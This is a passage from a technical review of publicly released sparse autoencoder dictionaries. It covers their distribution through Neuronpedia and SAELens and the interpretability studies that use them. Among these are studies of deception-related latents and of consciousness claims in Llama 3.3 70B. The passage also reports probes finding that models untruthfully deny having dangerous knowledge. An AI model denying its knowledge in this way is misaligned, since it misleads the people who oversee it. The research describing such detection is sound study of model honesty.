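Untargeted synthetic data is a fair baseline, and targeting raised accuracy by almost six points over it. All of that gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests. The model complied with slightly more harmful ones than after training on either of the other 8,000-example mixtures. Alibaba Cloud's claim of roughly 15 times better data efficiency matches the ratio of 120,000 to 8,000 examples, but holds only for combined accuracy. Deng and colleagues didn't try finding gaps in the data by topic or wording, which would need no dictionary.

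### Fine-tuning against language switching

Multilingual models occasionally switch to the wrong language, such as by putting Chinese words in an English answer. Deng and colleagues found that the value of a Chinese-language latent, measured before the TopK rule, rises over the tokens before such a switch. Subtracting the latent's direction just before the switch made switching less common, while subtracting an unrelated language's direction had almost no effect.

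Their training method, SASFT, adds a penalty to ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On text in any language $j$ other than the unwanted one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_{s} \text{ReLU}\bigl(f_s(x) - \alpha_j\bigr),$$

where $f_s(x)$ is the value of an unwanted-language latent before TopK and $\alpha_j$ is its usual average in language $j$. If a Chinese latent averages −2 on English text, a token with a value of 1 adds 3 to the sum and a token with −2.5 adds nothing. The finished model doesn't need the dictionary.

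The table gives the percentage of responses with unwanted text after training on 210,000 examples. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method.

| Model | Method | Chinese | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | SFT | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| | SFT + GRPO | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| | SFT + penalty | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| | SASFT | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
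| | SFT + GRPO | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| | SFT + penalty | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| | SASFT | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The SASFT experiment has the strongest baselines in the paper. SASFT's advantage is clear on the small model but uneven on the larger one. For Chinese on Qwen3-8B, reliably distinguishing 0.66% from 0.70% would take more than 300,000 responses per method. The paper describes SASFT as consistently better, but with 110,000 training examples, GRPO did slightly better on Russian for Qwen3-8B (0.06% against 0.07%).

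Side effects were mixed. In the run to suppress Chinese with 110,000 examples, Qwen3-8B scored 2.1 points lower than after plain SFT on MMLU, a knowledge test, and 2.4 points higher on HumanEval, a programming test. The baselines don't include blocking Chinese characters during generation, which would be simpler for products that never need those characters.

### Reinforcement learning against repetition

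Models sometimes get stuck repeating the same text until they reach the length limit. Deng and colleagues looked for latents whose activation grew between the first and last occurrence of a repeated token. Strengthening these latents induced repetition, and suppressing them reduced it. The latents were also active when Qwen3-8B repeated a question on request or copied out multiple-choice options, so a penalty like SASFT's might have damaged useful repetition.

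The team first tried steering towards better answers, but steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and risked making the text less fluent. They then used it to produce bad examples for training with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Endless repetition is rare in ordinary samples, which gives the model little chance to learn to avoid it, so the team generated one answer in every group with the repetition latents strengthened.

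They measured repetition on about 10,000 held-out prompts for Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the paper's charts, repetition fell quickly to a very low level in all three, while ordinary DAPO reduced it only modestly. Scores on MGSM, a multilingual math test, rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points from before reinforcement learning, compared with changes of −0.3 to 1.1 under ordinary DAPO. Instruction-following scores fell by 0.7 to 2.1 points.

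Ordinary DAPO was the only baseline. The result is good evidence that adding repetitive answers to the training groups helps. But a developer could also make such answers by pasting the same sentence repeatedly, or could penalize repetition directly in the reward. Until someone tests these options, it is unclear whether the dictionary is necessary.

### Studies by other groups

The paper's own evidence on steering is two examples without a baseline, one removing stray Chinese and one producing classical Chinese prose. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compares a method that steers with latents from several layers against alternatives. On Qwen3.5-27B, the method reduced toxic output more than the alternatives at three of four steering strengths and kept the text fluent, using settings carried over unchanged from smaller models. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses the Qwen3-1.7B and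 8B dictionaries, alongside Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. Neither study repeats the Qwen team's classification, benchmark or training experiments.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reports about 34% reconstruction error for Qwen-Scope at layer 31 of Qwen3-8B, compared with about 14% for Gemma Scope 2 on Gemma 3. Layer 31 was chosen for its reconstruction error.

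Checking reconstruction also requires activations from the right site. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, an initial check of the last-layer Qwen3-1.7B dictionary gave 82% of variance explained instead of about half, because it used activations from four layers too early. The last set of activations Hugging Face's software returns doesn't match the dictionary either, because the model has already applied its final normalisation to them.

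## How Neuronpedia and SAELens distribute the dictionaries

Organisations that train dictionaries usually publish them on Hugging Face, in whatever file format their own code uses. SAELens is a free Python library that loads dictionaries from many releases with the same command. Neuronpedia is a free website with a page for each latent. Both come from the organisation Decode, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026).

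### From upload to latent page

Google's 16K dictionary for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has a different name at each stage.

| Stage | Place | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hugging Face | `google/gemma-scope-2b-pt-res` |
| List of pretrained SAEs | SAELens | release `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`, identifier `layer_12/width_16k/canonical` |
| Latent pages | Neuronpedia | model `gemma-2-2b`, source `12-gemmascope-res-16k`, latents 0 to 16,383 |

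The SAELens entry maps a release name to a Hugging Face repository and an identifier to one dictionary in it. Google trained dictionaries at several sparsity levels for this layer and width, and "canonical" refers to one of them. The name doesn't include the L0, so anyone reporting a result has to look it up. The SAELens documentation uses this dictionary as its loading example. Calling `SAE.from_pretrained` with the release and identifier in the table downloads the weights and returns the dictionary.

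The user then passes in activations. A 128-token passage gives 128 vectors of length 2,304, and the dictionary turns each into 16,384 latent strengths. The dictionary accepts any vectors of that length, so a user who passes in activations from the wrong layer, such as layer 11, gets meaningless strengths and no error message.

### Founders, funders and size

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 small's neurons. It soon became a game in which players described neurons. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that they wrote over 10,000 descriptions, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024, Lin dropped the game and rebuilt the site for SAE researchers, with direction from Joseph Bloom, who had just trained his GPT-2 dictionaries. The Long Term Future Fund paid for the first year. In November 2026,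 Neuronpedia's listed supporters included Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund.

SAELens lists Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin as its authors. Chanin, who audited the SAEBench tests, now leads the development of SAELens. Decode collects donations for Neuronpedia and SAELens on a single page.

In November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed 43 models, up from 11 in March 2025, and 37 releases, some of which are other tools rather than dictionaries. The page also advertises a search over 50 million latents and vectors, but this figure looks out of date. Lin counted more than 60 million latents and other concepts in March 2025, before Gemma Scope 2 existed. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues counted over 64 million for Gemma Scope 2, which brings the total to at least 124 million.

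Most Gemma Scope 2 latents probably have no Neuronpedia page. The release's every-layer SAEs alone have about 314 million latents, counting each width once. SAELens's documentation links to a table of the dictionaries the library can load but gives no total.

### What a latent page shows

Neuronpedia runs the language model and the dictionary over a sample of text and records where each latent fires. The sample size varies. For the 256K dictionary at layer 40 of Gemma 3's 27B chat model, Neuronpedia used 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, or 122 million tokens, from two collections of chat data. For a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma 2 2B, it used 2.1 million tokens from the Pile.

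| Part of the page | How Neuronpedia computes it |
|---|---|
| Top activating texts | finds the passages where the latent is strongest |
| Activation histogram | counts the tokens at each level of strength |
| Density | divides the number of tokens on which the latent fires by the total |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | compares the latent's decoder direction with the model's output weights |
| Description | gives a language model some of the information above and asks for a short label |

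The promoted tokens depend only on weights. The model's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $W_U$ with one row per token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. Multiplying the same matrix by a latent's decoder direction $d_i$,

$$W_U\,d_i,$$

gives the latent's direct effect on each score. Neuronpedia lists the tokens with the highest and lowest values. This leaves out any effect that passes through later layers, so it is a better guide to late latents than to early ones.

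Latent 1025 at layer 5 of the Gemma 2 2B cross-layer transcoder shows why a user should check more than one part of the page. Neuronpedia describes it as "investigations and explorations". Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote this description using Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* method, which supplies only the top activating tokens and the 24 tokens of text around each. The promoted tokens, which include "our" (0.69), "the" (0.67), "whether" (0.58), "identity" (0.57) and the Chinese for "what is", suggest something different.

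None of these words means investigation, but several could follow a verb such as "investigate" or "explore", so the latent may help the model predict what someone is investigating. Someone who strengthened it to make Gemma write about investigations might only get more clauses beginning with "whether". The evidence is weak, because layer 5 is early and the list also contains fragments such as "OURCE". A user could test the latent on new sentences. If it fired on "we will explore whether" but not on "the investigation ended in May", the description would be too broad.

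For another latent, which Neuronpedia labels "documentation links and related topics", the most suppressed tokens include "documentation", and the most promoted include "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation". This would make sense if the latent fired on a link to documentation and predicted the page's title, but that explanation also needs testing on new text. Neuronpedia has offered such tests since its 2024 relaunch because top examples can mislead.

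In June 2025, Neuronpedia introduced the *np_max-act-logits* method, which also gives the labelling model the ten tokens that a latent most promotes. Labels can still be unusable. For one latent in a Gemma 3 transcoder, Neuronpedia stored the labelling model's unfinished reasoning as the description, including a reminder to write 3 to 20 words.

Latent labels also change. Neuronpedia's November 2025 update, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, announced new labels for many Gemma Scope dictionaries. A paper that quotes a label should therefore also give the latent's number and the date.

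### What users can do without their own hardware

Neuronpedia users can search latent descriptions by meaning, or enter a passage and see which latents fire most strongly on it. They can steer a model and choose the steering strength, temperature and seed. They can also generate attribution graphs for models including Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-4B and some Gemma 3 models. For Qwen3-1.7B, the graphs also cover attention, using dictionaries from the Fudan team, as Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*.

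Most of this is also available through an API that limits the number of requests. Researchers who want data on many latents can download activations, descriptions and metadata in bulk. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) asks them to do this instead of requesting latents one at a time.

Search and steering on new text work only if Neuronpedia keeps the model running on a server. It did so for more than 20 models in June 2026, according to Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*. Support for the large releases was uneven in mid-2026:

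| Release | Search on new text |
|---|---|
| Llama Scope | yes, across all residual-stream layers |
| Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary | yes |
| EleutherAI's 64x dictionary for layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B | no, descriptions only |
| Qwen-Scope | no, but users could ask the team to enable it |

Lin and Chanin list pages for only three of Qwen-Scope's 544 dictionaries, one each from the 2B, 9B and 27B models of the Qwen3.5 family. Anyone who wants to use the rest has to download the weights.

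### How a third party adds a dictionary

The easiest way to share a dictionary is to train it with SAELens and upload it to Hugging Face. Anyone can then load it with the repository's name and the file path, without approval from Decode. For example, dams2005 shares dictionaries for a reasoning model this way in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*.

To give a dictionary a short name in SAELens, a contributor proposes a change to the library's list. In September 2025, for example, SAELens (2025) added Andy Arditi's dictionaries for Llama and Qwen in version 6.12.0. If another library produced the dictionary, someone also has to write a loader to convert its format.

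Adding a dictionary to Neuronpedia takes more work from Decode. The contributor fills in a short form, and someone has to run the model over a text sample to build the pages. Lin wrote in 2025 that the team's engineering time limited how many collaborations it could take on. Since then, contributors have been able to run their own copy of the site, generate the data there and send it to Decode for others to import.

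Neither SAELens's documentation nor Neuronpedia's launch announcement sets a minimum score for reconstruction or interpretability, so a listing doesn't show that a dictionary is good. The tests mentioned in SAELens's release notes concern loading. Neuronpedia's announcement proposed recording benchmark results for every hosted dictionary, but the site's comparison tool covers the roughly 200 SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues evaluated for SAEBench.

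Neuronpedia can also list incomplete work. It opened its Gemma Scope 2 pages in January 2026 while some models still lacked pages and labels. Its listing for the EleutherAI layer 29 dictionary linked to the weights but carried the note "No Configuration Found". Outside Neuronpedia, OpenInterp's *Watch language models think* advertised a 65K Qwen3.6-27B dictionary that was still training.

When Google's team deleted the Gemma Scope dictionaries trained with a nonstandard learning rate, one member warned that existing SAELens calls would fail with a confusing error. The discussion under Aric's *Removing SAEs with LR != 7e-5* includes a suggestion for a clearer error message containing the code for the older version of the repository, where the files remain available.

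### The Qwen3.8-27B code dictionaries

An individual contributor uploaded *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which has a TopK dictionary with 40,960 latents for each of the model's 64 layers. Each dictionary was trained on 110 million tokens of code and coding tasks, about a fifth as many as Qwen-Scope used. At 16-bit precision, the 64 dictionaries take up about 54 GB.

The contributor made them to help train a small draft model that speeds up Qwen by guessing its next tokens. Masking the top 1,000 code-related latents reduced the acceptance of those guesses by 18.3%, while masking random latents had almost no effect. The stated FVU is between 0.06 and 0.23, depending on the layer. The model card doesn't specify whether these figures include the few extremely long activation vectors that distorted the averages for Qwen-Scope.

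The earlier checkpoints, also in the repository and trained on 50 million tokens, may be better for studying Qwen's reasoning. According to the card, they reconstruct reasoning text with a loss of 8.5% instead of 16% on the contributor's measure. The additional training on code apparently made the later dictionaries more specialised.

The files use their own format, so SAELens needs a custom loader that multiplies the activations by a stored constant, subtracts a bias, applies the encoder and TopK, and reverses the scaling after decoding. The card's formula for these steps is missing an opening bracket and breaks off. Neuronpedia's November 2026 list doesn't include Qwen3.8, so there are no latent pages to check the loader's output against.

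Official releases can have careless documentation too. McDougall and colleagues' card for the dictionaries of Gemma 3's 4B chat model mislabels one folder as belonging to the 270M base model and has "Paper link here" where the citation should be. Their files do at least come with a loader.

### Newer tools beside the dictionaries

Neuronpedia has expanded well beyond SAEs. In 2026, it added several tools from Anthropic and its research fellows:

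- Assistant Axis, released in January, tracks how far a chat model drifts from its usual character.
- Natural language autoencoders, released in May, translate an activation vector directly into a few paragraphs of text. A second model turns the text back into a vector as a check.
- HeadVis, released in June, has pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.
- The Jacobian lens, released in July, lists the concepts a model appears to be holding in mind. Neuronpedia soon offered it for 36 models.

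Neuronpedia also added 8.6 million neurons for nine models in November, along with ICA Lens, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Adding neurons partly returns the site to its original subject.

Lin and Chanin fed the direction of a dictionary latent into a natural language autoencoder and sometimes got a description that matched the texts that most activate the latent. This could be cheaper than using a frontier model to describe latents. They don't know why it works, and they warn readers not to rely on it because these autoencoders can also produce false statements.

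The expansion requires more computing power. In August 2026, Neuronpedia released the software that now runs its models. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this software processes text over 40 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face library. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, expects it to allow larger models and higher request limits.

### What would survive a closure

Decode runs both projects, so losing funding or a few key people could affect both at once. The weights would be safe, since the organisations that trained them keep them in their own Hugging Face accounts.

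Losing SAELens would mostly be an inconvenience. Its MIT licence is permissive, installed copies would keep working, and an experienced programmer can write the encoder and decoder in a few lines. The upkeep of its loaders for dozens of formats would be harder to replace, because mistakes there are easy to miss. In September 2025, SAELens fixed an error in how it converted its own older TopK dictionaries. An earlier update corrected the width it listed for Llama Scope's larger dictionaries. Because so many researchers use the library, such a mistake can affect many studies, though a single fix also reaches all of them.

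Losing Neuronpedia would do more damage. Its code has been public since March 2025, also under the MIT licence, and Ecosyste.ms counted 98 forks (copies that others can develop separately) in April 2026. The exported data is public too, but Decode hosts it, so it would survive only if somebody had copied it. Links from papers to latent pages would break, and live search and steering would stop until someone else paid for the servers. Users of Goodfire's hosted API faced a similar loss in February 2026, but Neuronpedia was available to take over part of the service.

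If the descriptions were lost, researchers could generate new ones. Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million latents costs $200. At that rate, labelling 124 million would cost about $25,000, plus the cost of running every model over text again. The new labels would often differ from those quoted in published papers.

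## What released dictionaries revealed about model behaviour

Many researchers have studied a language model's behaviour using dictionaries that other people trained. Some downloaded the dictionary weights, and others used a hosted copy.

### Known and unknown names

A chat model asked about a basketball player who doesn't exist may admit that it has no information or invent a birthplace. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that influence which it does. They used Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B instead of training their own, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

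They collected the names of players, films, cities and songs and asked the model for facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the names in between. They then recorded which latents fired on the last token of each name. If $f_{j,t}$ is the share of names of type $t$ on which latent $j$ fires, its score for known names is

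$$s_j = \min_t \left( f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} \right).$$

A latent that fires on 90% of known players and 10% of unknown ones, but on 50% of known songs and 40% of unknown ones, scores only 0.1, the smaller of the two differences. A latent scores high only if it separates known from unknown names in all four types. The score for latents that detect unknown names subtracts the known rate from the unknown rate instead.

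The latents that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top latent for unknown names fired on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". On 283 song titles released after the models' training cutoff, the latents for unknown names fired more often and those for known names less often.

To test whether latents affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and added a latent's direction to the residual stream. As a baseline, they used ten random latents at the same layer and strength. Adding the latent for unknown names made the model decline almost every question. Adding the latent for known names reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a made-up player. Removing the unknown-name direction from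 every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream cut refusals sharply. Effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Google had trained these dictionaries on the base model, which suggests that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. Part of that mechanism involves some attention heads in later layers, which extract facts from the last token of a name and attend to that token more for known names. Strengthening the unknown-name latent reduced this attention even for famous names.

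Ferrando and colleagues also found latents that predict wrong answers before the model gives them. One came from a public dictionary that Bloom trained for the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model. This latent activates on text about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation. Its AUROC was 73, so it ranked a random wrong answer above a random correct one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

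The steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations they were added to, so they pushed the model far outside its normal range. The interpretation is also less certain than the effect, because names a model can answer questions about tend to be common in its training text, and a latent that only detects common names would pass most of these tests.

### How an attribution graph is built

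Ferrando and colleagues followed the effect of their latents by examining attention heads. Attribution graphs, which McDougall and colleagues used to compare transcoders, trace such influences automatically. Building one takes four steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and every active transcoder latent.
2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder and add the transcoder's error on this prompt as a fixed vector. The altered model then gives the same output as the original.
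3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. Each latent's value before its activation rule is now a linear function of the nodes before it, and one backward pass gives the direct effect of every earlier node.
4. Repeat this for the other latents and the likeliest next tokens, then drop the nodes and edges with little influence.

The edge from latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ has the weight

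$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, d_s^{\top} J\, e_t,$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$, $d_s$ its decoder direction and $e_t$ the encoder direction of $t$. The matrix $J$ describes how the frozen parts of the model carry a signal from one to the other, including from one token to another through attention. If $s$ has strength 4 and the remaining terms multiply to 0.5, $s$ adds 2 to the value of $t$.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free library that builds, displays and tests these graphs. The first two developed it as fellows at Anthropic. The library loads the transcoders' decoders from disk only when needed, so Gemma 2 2B fits on a free Google Colab graphics card with 15 GB of memory. Graphs still grow quickly with prompt length. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential latents.

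### One graph on Gemma 2 2B

One of the library's demonstrations uses Gemma Scope's transcoders and the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays" in Spanish). Gemma continues with "baloncesto" (basketball). Hanna and colleagues built the graph, read the texts that activate its main latents, and grouped similar latents by hand.

The basketball group includes latents at layers 1, 4 and 7 on the token "Jordan", and others at layers 18 and 21 on the last token, "al". A separate group of 13 latents for Spanish or other non-English text appears only at layers 17 to 25, all on "al". In this graph, latents for the sport first appear many layers before those for the language of the answer.

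To test this reading, they multiplied the Spanish latents by −2 while Gemma wrote. Gemma continued with "baloncesto en la NBA" without the change and "basket for the Boston Celtics" with it, so the language changed but the sport stayed the same. The demonstration gives only one continuation for each setting and has no control with random latents. Multiplying by −2 also pushes the model away from Spanish instead of just switching the latents off.

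Error nodes limit how much a graph like this can explain, because they contain whatever the transcoders failed to predict. The usual measure is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from the input tokens through latents, without passing through error nodes. Hanna and colleagues don't report this score for the Jordan graph, although anyone can calculate it from the matrix the library returns. In tests by Shabalin and Piotrowski, Google's transcoders scored higher than a sparse selection of MLP neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. Keeping every neuron gives a score of 1, since nothing is left out.

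The library's other main example did require new training. For the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Hanna and colleagues used their own cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million latents. They found a group of latents for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". Suppressing this group and strengthening latents for California made "Sacramento" the most likely answer, at 30%, and reduced "Austin" from 44% to 9%. They published the transcoder, so later users can repeat the experiment without training one.

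*CodeCircuit* (2026) uses Gemma Scope's transcoders to build graphs for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, then uses the graphs to judge whether code the model wrote is correct. All the tracing ran on one graphics card, but the researchers skipped prompts longer than 550 characters to keep the graphs manageable. Grouping latents by hand is another bottleneck, which *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce.

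### Claims of experience in Llama 3.3 70B

Berg and colleagues used Goodfire's 70B dictionary through the Ember API to study why a model sometimes claims to have subjective experience. One explanation is that the model is playing a role, in which case strengthening latents for deception and roleplay should produce more such claims.

The researchers first told Llama to focus on its own focusing, without mentioning consciousness. After it responded, they asked whether it was conscious in that moment and told it to answer honestly. During the exchange, they steered the model with latents whose labels include "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In the main test, each trial used two to four of these latents at once.

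The result was the opposite of the roleplay prediction. Llama produced claims of consciousness in 96% of 50 trials with the latents suppressed and in 16% of 50 trials with them strengthened. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role when it denies experience.

In three control conditions (an opening about writing Roman history, an opening about generating ideas about consciousness, and no opening), Llama made no claims of experience, whether the latents were suppressed or strengthened. Steering had little effect on violent, sexual or other content that safety training discourages, so suppression doesn't seem to switch off that training in general. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama scored 44% with the latents suppressed and 20% with them strengthened, which supports the view that the latents are related to honesty.

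However, Berg and colleagues compare TruthfulQA scores only between the two directions of steering and give no score for the unsteered model, so most of the difference could come from strengthened deception latents making the answers worse. Their main experiment also lacks a test with random latents. They suppress a latent by subtracting its direction, even on tokens where the latent is inactive. A latent's activation never goes below zero by itself, so this does more than remove deception from the model's processing.

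Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, examined models' answers about their own sentience using simple classifiers instead of a dictionary. They trained the classifiers on activations from questions with known answers to detect whether a model internally treats "yes" as true. Some of the training questions asked about dangerous knowledge that models tend to deny having. On a separate set of such denials, the best classifier indicated that the models were being untruthful. On questions about the models' own sentience, its output was mostly consistent with their denials.

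In Llama 3.1 70B, a prompt similar to the one Berg and colleagues used raised the average probability of "yes" to questions about the model's own experience from 0.22 to 0.45, while the classifier's estimate rose only from 0.20 to 0.22. But the same prompt lowered the probability of "yes" to the same questions about humans from 0.96 to 0.62. Some of the apparent rise in self-reported experience may therefore come from a general loss of confidence.

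Kaiser and Enderby suggest that steering might change what the model represents as true instead of stopping it from lying. They didn't steer the models, so this is untested. Running their classifier on a steered Llama would be a good way to test it.

Another possibility, raised in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), is that the model learned from human writing how people describe experience and reproduces such descriptions without representing this as a performance. Berg and colleagues had listed this among their own study's limitations. Claims of experience would then not depend on deception latents. This would explain why strengthening those latents doesn't increase the claims, but not why doing so reduces them so much.

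The experiment shows that a few directions strongly affect Llama's statements about itself after one kind of prompt. It can't establish whether the claims or the denials are true.

### Recovery from irrelevant steering

In a later study, McKenzie and colleagues used Goodfire's Llama dictionaries and Gemma Scope, without training any of their own, to test whether a model can recover when steering pushes it off topic. The group includes two researchers from the work on self-reports, and its study has the random-latent control that the earlier work lacks.

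Researchers gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability, while strengthening an unrelated latent. They adjusted the strength for each latent so that first attempts averaged about 30 points out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the answers and counted a new attempt only when the tested model openly started again, with words such as "Wait, that's not right".

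When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 responses and improved it in 3.8%. The other four models improved theirs in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted its answer in 7,892 trials. The five models differ in training as well as size, so the study can't show why the largest did best.

The team then searched for latents that responded differently depending on whether an answer matched its question or belonged to a different one, and found 26. Setting these to zero lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Zeroing random latents that fired equally often and equally strongly gave a rate of 4.2%, a change within the margin of error. On 20 new requests, zeroing the chosen latents reduced recovery by 30% to 45%.

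About half of the 26 latents were at least as active when the text was on topic as when it was off topic. Removing only that half also reduced recovery, which wouldn't be expected if the latents simply detected off-topic text.

Another control suggests that a model can notice the problem just by reading the off-topic text, without special access to its internal state. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama the off-topic openings from earlier responses, it started again in 7% to 13.5% of cases. These new attempts succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for the steered model.

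It is harder to explain why Llama stays on topic after correcting itself. Under continued steering, it averaged 8.7 points with no opening text, 30.4 after a clean, on-topic opening, and 54.5 in the text after its own correction. McKenzie and colleagues can't yet tell whether the correction provides better context or whether some internal process helps the model resist the steering.

### Comparing models and layers

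A suite that covers every layer also lets researchers compare models. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examined dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B using only the weights. They compared each latent's encoder direction with the tokens a model takes as input, and its decoder direction with the tokens the model can output.

In Gemma, latents that recognise a particular input word and latents that promote a particular output word were both common in early and late layers and rarer in between. In Llama, latents that recognise input words were common early and almost absent after the first third of the layers, while the share that promote output words rose from near zero to over half in the last layer. The difference is probably because Gemma uses the same matrix to read and write tokens, while Llama uses two. Early Llama latents rarely promote particular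 words, which is a second reason not to rely on the promoted tokens Neuronpedia lists for them.

Liu and Deng tested whether these matches matter by switching off latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama and measuring how much the score of each latent's top token changed. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the score changed more than when they switched off a comparison latent of similar size that fired at the same position.

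Large suites make it easy to repeat an analysis. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* uses Gemma Scope 2 to test how well latents' labels hold across languages, scripts and rewordings. It analyses every layer of Gemma 3 27B, repeats the main tests on the 1B and 12B models, varies width and L0, and also tests Llama Scope, finding the same main pattern throughout.

Gaps in coverage also affect which layers researchers study. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studies the assistant's character and other personas in Gemma 3 4B at layers 9, 17 and 22, because dictionaries with the chosen width and sparsity are available for only four layers and steering at the remaining layer had little effect. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) is limited to layer 19 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, because Goodfire's release has a dictionary only for that layer,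 with 65,536 latents.

### What one study would have cost

The study of known and unknown names illustrates the work that released dictionaries can save. Without them, Ferrando and colleagues could have trained a 16K residual-stream dictionary for every layer of the two Gemma models, using 4 billion tokens as Google did and running each model only once.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
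| Dictionaries | 26 | 42 |
| Weights in all dictionaries | 2.0 billion | 4.9 billion |
| Operations to train them | 4.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Operations to run the model | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The total is about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 0.4% of the compute for Gemma Scope. At the speed implied by Ameisen and colleagues' estimates for cross-layer transcoders, this would take about 140 hours on one H100 and cost about $400 at $3 an hour.

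That is surprisingly little, but it assumes that every run succeeds the first time at a single sparsity level. It excludes Llama Scope and the staff time needed to write and debug the training code, which could easily cost a small group more than the hardware. Mistakes can also go unnoticed until other people examine the code, as happened with Bloom's faulty ghost gradients.

A group could also train its dictionaries for less time. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) uses 50 million tokens for some of its comparison dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, 1/80 of what Google used for its smallest dictionaries. Shorter training might lower the usual scores only slightly, judging by the Qwen3-8B results in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*.

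Training one dictionary like Goodfire's for Llama 3.3 70B on a billion tokens would take about 53 H100-hours by the same method, or $160, not counting the work of splitting the model across several GPUs.

### Questions that still need new dictionaries

One way to find how two models differ is to train a crosscoder on the activations of both at once, with a separate decoder for each. If a latent's decoder vector is close to zero for one model, the concept it represents may be specific to the other. Google's released crosscoders can't be used this way because they span several layers of a single model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study the effects of fine-tuning, but a researcher with a newly fine-tuned model still has to check that an existing dictionary fits it.

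Studying new kinds of input can also require training new dictionaries. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 4B combines images and text. It uses transcoders that the researchers trained on their own dataset, although Google had released transcoders for the same model two months before the paper appeared.

Reasoning models are another gap in the open releases. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), the researchers trained their own dictionaries on the last layer of several reasoning models. They had only enough computing power to compare layers in Qwen3-8B, where latents for reasoning strategies were rare up to layer 11 and common from layer 23 onwards.

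## How released dictionaries fare against simpler methods

Researchers can detect a known concept in a model's activations by training an ordinary probe, and can change a model's output by writing a prompt. Both take far less compute than training a dictionary. Because Gemma Scope and Llama Scope are public, outside researchers can test whether SAE latents do these jobs better. A third use, discovering concepts or mistakes that nobody thought to look for, is harder to test because there is no list of right answers.

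### Detecting a known concept

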